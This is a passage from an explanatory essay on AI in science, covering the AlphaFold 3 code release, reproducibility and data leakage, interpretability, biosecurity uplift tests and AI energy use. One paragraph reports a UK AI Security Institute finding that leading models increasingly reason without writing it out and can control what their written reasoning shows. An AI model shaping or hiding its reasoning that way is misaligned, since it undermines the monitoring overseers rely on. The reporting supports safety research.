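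Dunbrack, Wankowicz, Beltrao and seven other scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They objected that outsiders could neither check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims properly nor build on the system. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program written for people to read, but they expected it to take months to turn into working software. They also warned that the cost of training such models was becoming prohibitive for universities, leaving much of the research to companies. Publishing the code would not solve that problem, but publishing a trained model would spare universities the cost of training their own.

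After more than 500 people had signed the letter, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs responded by saying they would release the model for academic use within six months. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) dates the letter's submission to 14 May, six days after the paper came out. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of the month.

On 11 November 2024, a week before the forum, Isomorphic Labs announced the release of AlphaFold 3's code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The companies had kept their promise with days to spare. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* reported that only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, charities and government bodies, could use the weights and the predictions made with them. This excluded scientists at small biotechnology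 companies. With its Google.org grant, the Sainsbury Laboratory is using AlphaFold 3 to predict how plants' immune receptors interact with pathogens, to help breeders produce disease-resistant crops.

In their essay that month, Griffin and his colleagues wrote that when deciding how to release a model, Google DeepMind tries to balance wide adoption and validation by scientists against "commercial goals and other considerations, such as potential safety risks". They did not say how much each of these influenced the release of AlphaFold 3.

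Commercial interest explains the original restrictions better than safety does. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, mentioned biosecurity as one factor the journal considers when authors withhold code. But Jumper reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed any marginal biosecurity risk. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for itself and its pharmaceutical partners, while the public server excluded commercial work and new drug molecules. Wankowicz and her co-authors accepted that companies are entitled to protect a product, but objected that AlphaFold 3 had also received the standing of a scientific publication.

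The terms were much the same in 2026. Google offered the *AlphaFold 3* weights free through a request form, and licensed both the weights and the code only for non-commercial use. Applicants had to get the weights directly from Google and usually heard back within two or three working days. Google DeepMind granted access at its "sole discretion". The server was still available, with a restricted choice of molecules.

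Researchers outside Google DeepMind have been building an alternative to AlphaFold 3. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University started to reproduce the model from its pseudocode in 2024. OpenFold3 came out in October 2025, and Science News covered it in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Woody Sherman of the drug company Psivant Therapeutics chairs the OpenFold project's executive committee, a sign that businesses also want a model they do not have to get from Google.

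In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, which sells drug design, reported that its new system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. Academic scientists can still get AlphaFold 3, the 2024 model, from Google, but Isomorphic Labs (2026) described IsoDDE as "proprietary" in November, when it raised $5 billion from investors. Google DeepMind had by then broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reported in August that AlphaFold had largely done what its makers set out to do and that outside researchers were already carrying the work forward.

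## Warnings about reproducibility and safety

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3's missing code wanted to check the system as well as use it. At the forum, Alison Noble said, "We're moving so fast, we've got to be careful," according to Axios. She asked researchers to return to the basics of the scientific method, such as being able to reproduce an experiment's results.

### Reproducibility

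AI gives researchers new ways to publish results that nobody can repeat, and data leakage is one of the most common. Developers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another to measure how well it handles cases it has not seen. If the test examples, or close copies of them, end up in the training data, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. Another team testing it on new data will then get a worse result.

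In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reanalyzed several studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than decades-old statistical methods.

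*A new golden age of discovery* discusses leakage in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Publishing a benchmark lets other scientists criticise and improve it, but also makes it more likely to end up in a model's training data. Griffin and his colleagues saw no perfect solution, but they asked for new public benchmarks at regular intervals and for outside organisations to assess models. Some tests avoid the problem by using unpublished answers, though few fields have a regular supply of them. CASP, the protein contest, uses structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released, and First Proof did much the same with unpublished mathematics.

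A model can also get a misleading score without any leakage. Google DeepMind's weather researchers found that some measures favour vague forecasts. A model that predicts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that didn't occur, while a model that predicts light rain over the whole region is penalised less. The team therefore used more than 1,300 measures and also tested practical tasks, such as predicting a cyclone's track, but most users of a model will not repeat these careful tests.

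With closed models, outsiders also cannot search the training data for leaked test questions, and a company can change or withdraw a model after a scientist has published results that depend on it. AlphaFold 3 was closed for six months. On reliability, Griffin and his colleagues replied that science already suffers from selective reporting, statistical mistakes, fraud and a shortage of qualified reviewers. They recommended checklists for good practice and hoped AI would help standardise experiments and catch misleading claims. Those measures could reduce ordinary errors but would not give outsiders access to a closed model.

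### The Toner-Rodgers study

One of the essay's sources was later discredited. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a study of 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company's materials laboratory. The study reported that scientists with access to an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. It also reported that the best scientists gained most, because they were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to pursue. The paper attracted wide attention because economists had very few measurements of this kind.

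In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. MIT cited student privacy and did not explain what it had found. Nothing suggests that an AI system caused the problem. Readers could not check the data because the company was anonymous, a common weakness of research on how businesses use AI.

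*A new golden age of discovery* links to the study at least three times. The introduction cites it to support a statement that materials designed with AI are in development. The section on partnerships cites it as evidence that experienced materials scientists were essential for judging an AI model's suggestions. The section on the environment links to it in a passage suggesting that AI could help design materials for batteries and solar panels. None of these passages quotes the 44% figure.

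The essay's main argument does not depend on the study. Other evidence, including Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism of GNoME, better supports the need for experienced judges, and the passage about batteries expresses a hope about the future. The statement about materials already in development is weaker without the study. More importantly, the study was a rare attempt to measure whether AI makes a whole laboratory more productive. Most of the essay's other evidence is individual successes, many of them Google DeepMind's own, which cannot show how much a typical laboratory gains.

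### The 2026 discussion

Noble returned to reproducibility in May 2026, at the Nobel Prize Dialogue with Nurse and Hassabis. The organisers listed transparency and the "proprietary nature of AI tools" among the topics. In the first half, which is transcribed in *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), the speakers talked more about speed, rewards and data than about who owns the tools.

Noble said that the main concerns of the society's 2024 report, including reproducibility and access to data and computing power, were still relevant. She thought standards for data would have to differ between disciplines. She also blamed the way universities reward research: "We do not reward people for slowing down, particularly in academia". A researcher who is not first may struggle to publish at all, so few have a reason to spend time finding out how a method works.

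Hassabis largely agreed about the pace. He wanted more time to apply the scientific method to AI systems and to understand them "not just as black boxes", but said understanding was lagging behind performance. He attributed this to market forces, since chatbots had turned AI into a commercial technology. His own company, Google, is one of the largest competitors in that market and helps to create this pressure.

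Nurse spoke mostly as a user of AI. Machine learning had cut image analysis in his laboratory from days to minutes, and AlphaFold let his team test hypotheses quickly. He complained that biologists do not collect data uniformly, which makes it hard to combine results from different sources, a problem that opening up the models would not solve.

### Black boxes

Hassabis had been more hopeful in 2024. Ian Sample reported in the Guardian that he expected AI to leave the era of black boxes within five years, or by late 2029. At the forum he suggested studying AI "brains" with techniques from neuroscience, Axios reported. A neuroscientist might record which cells respond to a face, for example, and then check what happens when those cells are switched off. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside AI models, can do something similar with an artificial network, with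 the advantage that they can record and alter every part of it.

*A new golden age of discovery* describes two achievements of this work. In one, researchers trained a model to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. They then worked out how much each letter of the DNA contributed to the prediction, in terms that biologists already used. In the other, Google DeepMind extracted unfamiliar chess strategies from its program AlphaZero and taught them to human experts. Griffin and his colleagues acknowledged that many of these techniques have important limitations.

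They also argued that a model may be useful for the same reason it is hard to understand, which is that it combines far more variables than a person can follow. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's forecast. When researchers tried to build more existing knowledge into AlphaFold, its performance got worse. If that is generally true, scientists will sometimes have to choose between the most accurate model and one they can explain.

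Interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), described how Google DeepMind's own team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more limited, practical problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explained that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were making better progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

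Other evidence suggests that AI models are becoming less transparent. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which people can then inspect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows.

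Hassabis's forecast has three years left, and whether it comes true depends on what counts as leaving the black-box era. Existing tools show part of what a model is doing. A full explanation of a leading model looks further away than his forecast implied, because two of the main teams working on the problem have turned to narrower goals.

Scientists can often trust a prediction without knowing how the model reached it, if they can test it. A biologist can compare an AlphaFold structure with a measured one. AlphaFold also gives each prediction a confidence score, a feature the team developed after talking to scientists. Jumper joined a panel on this question at the 2026 Lindau meeting, an annual gathering of Nobel laureates and young scientists in Germany. In *AI Is Changing Science*, Mihai (2026) summarized the laureates' view that trust still comes from "old-fashioned testing". Testing works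 less well when an experiment would take years, or when a wrong answer could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

### Accidents and misuse

Siddhartha Mukherjee gave the forum's bleakest forecast. Sample quoted him as saying it was almost inevitable that "some version of an AI Fukushima" would happen in his lifetime. In 2011 a tsunami cut off cooling power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Germany then decided to close its own nuclear plants earlier than planned, so the comparison suggests a loss of public support for AI as well as direct harm. It is unclear from the phrase what would go wrong or how bad it would be, and after two years it is too early to judge the forecast.

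Manyika named viruses and bioweapons as dangers. Biologists face a dual-use problem, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or cause an outbreak. Many AI companies try to prevent misuse by listing the kinds of content a model should not produce and testing whether it complies. Griffin and his colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably draw up such a list for biology. Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and lists tend to cover past threats, such as viruses from earlier outbreaks, but miss new ones.

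They suggested testing a model's dangerous capabilities, or its "uplift", which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. The results would still need interpretation, because a model that helps to plan experiments is useful to almost every biologist, and the risk also depends on who can access it and what they intend to do. They thought the research community should work together on these tests, which are too difficult for each laboratory to develop alone. They discussed misuse under the ingredients for successful research and left it out of their chapter on risks.

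Hong and colleagues have since measured uplift directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a small benefit or show what trained biologists could do with the stronger models of late 2026.

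Developers' own assessments are less reassuring. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026 the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Companies still set these thresholds themselves and decide whether a model has crossed them, although Griffin and his colleagues had wanted a shared effort.

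The press reports and Kundu's account include little about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators do not want and cannot stop. The subject was more prominent in May 2026, when Hassabis said artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away. According to the summary published with *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, he also said researchers had not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The summary wrongly names him as chair of the Royal Society's report, so it is weaker evidence than the transcript.

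### Energy

Sample also reported a disagreement about AI's energy use. Hassabis told the forum that the benefits would far outweigh it, and pointed to possible advances in batteries, superconductors and nuclear fusion. Berhe, the soil scientist from the infrastructure panel, was not convinced. She had recently directed the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, a major funder of research in these areas.

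Data centres use electricity now, while the better battery or working fusion plant in Hassabis's comparison may arrive decades later or not at all. *A new golden age of discovery* acknowledges that the climate benefits are "less immediate, less clear, but potentially much larger". It also notes the lack of any known comprehensive estimate of AI's direct emissions. It cites a 2021 estimate that large data centres caused 0.1 to 0.2% of global emissions, but that estimate predates ChatGPT and the building boom that followed.

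According to an internal Google DeepMind analysis cited in the essay, training AlphaFold 2 used roughly as much energy as working out the structures of fewer than ten proteins in the laboratory. AlphaFold therefore looks like an excellent use of electricity, even if most of its 200 million predictions are never used. The essay also notes that such models depend on laboratory work, so they do not eliminate the energy used in experiments.

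AlphaFold, however, is a small, specialised system that accounts for very little of Google's energy use. Google also runs chatbots, search and cloud services for billions of people, and a good result for AlphaFold cannot show that the energy used by those services is worthwhile. The fairest test of Hassabis's claim would separate scientific uses of AI from everything else, but Google does not publish separate energy figures for them.

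According to Google's environmental report for 2024, the year of the forum, its data centres used about 30.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, 27% more than the year before. The company reported that emissions from that electricity fell by 12%, helped by new clean-energy projects. But its total emissions, which include parts of its supply chain, rose by 11% to 11.5 million tonnes, 51% more than in 2019.

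Forecasts for the whole industry have varied widely. In December 2024, an eWeek article prompted by Mukherjee's remark cited an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres could use up to 1,050 terawatt-hours a year by 2026. The agency's main projection in 2025 was about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, so the earlier upper estimate was probably too high. But Enlit, an energy-industry publication, quoted the IEA as expecting demand from data centres built for AI to more than quadruple by 2030. The same article described Emily Shuckburgh, a climate scientist who has worked with AI for about a decade, as a firm supporter of its use in energy.

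### Public dialogue

In the forum's closing session, Nurse called for public dialogue about such fears. According to Kundu, McLean and Gur had already stressed transparency as a way to build trust, and speakers repeatedly noted that scientists get little credit for public engagement. In 2026, Noble made a similar complaint about careful research. Universities and funders would have to change what they reward to solve either problem, and Google has little power to change that.

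The forum was a poor setting for public dialogue because its hosts chose the audience. The Nobel Prize dialogue in 2026 was more open. It was free, anyone could register, and demand was high enough for a waiting list and an overflow room. The moderator used questions from the audience, so attendees could put their concerns to Hassabis, but they had no say in how Google DeepMind develops or releases its systems.
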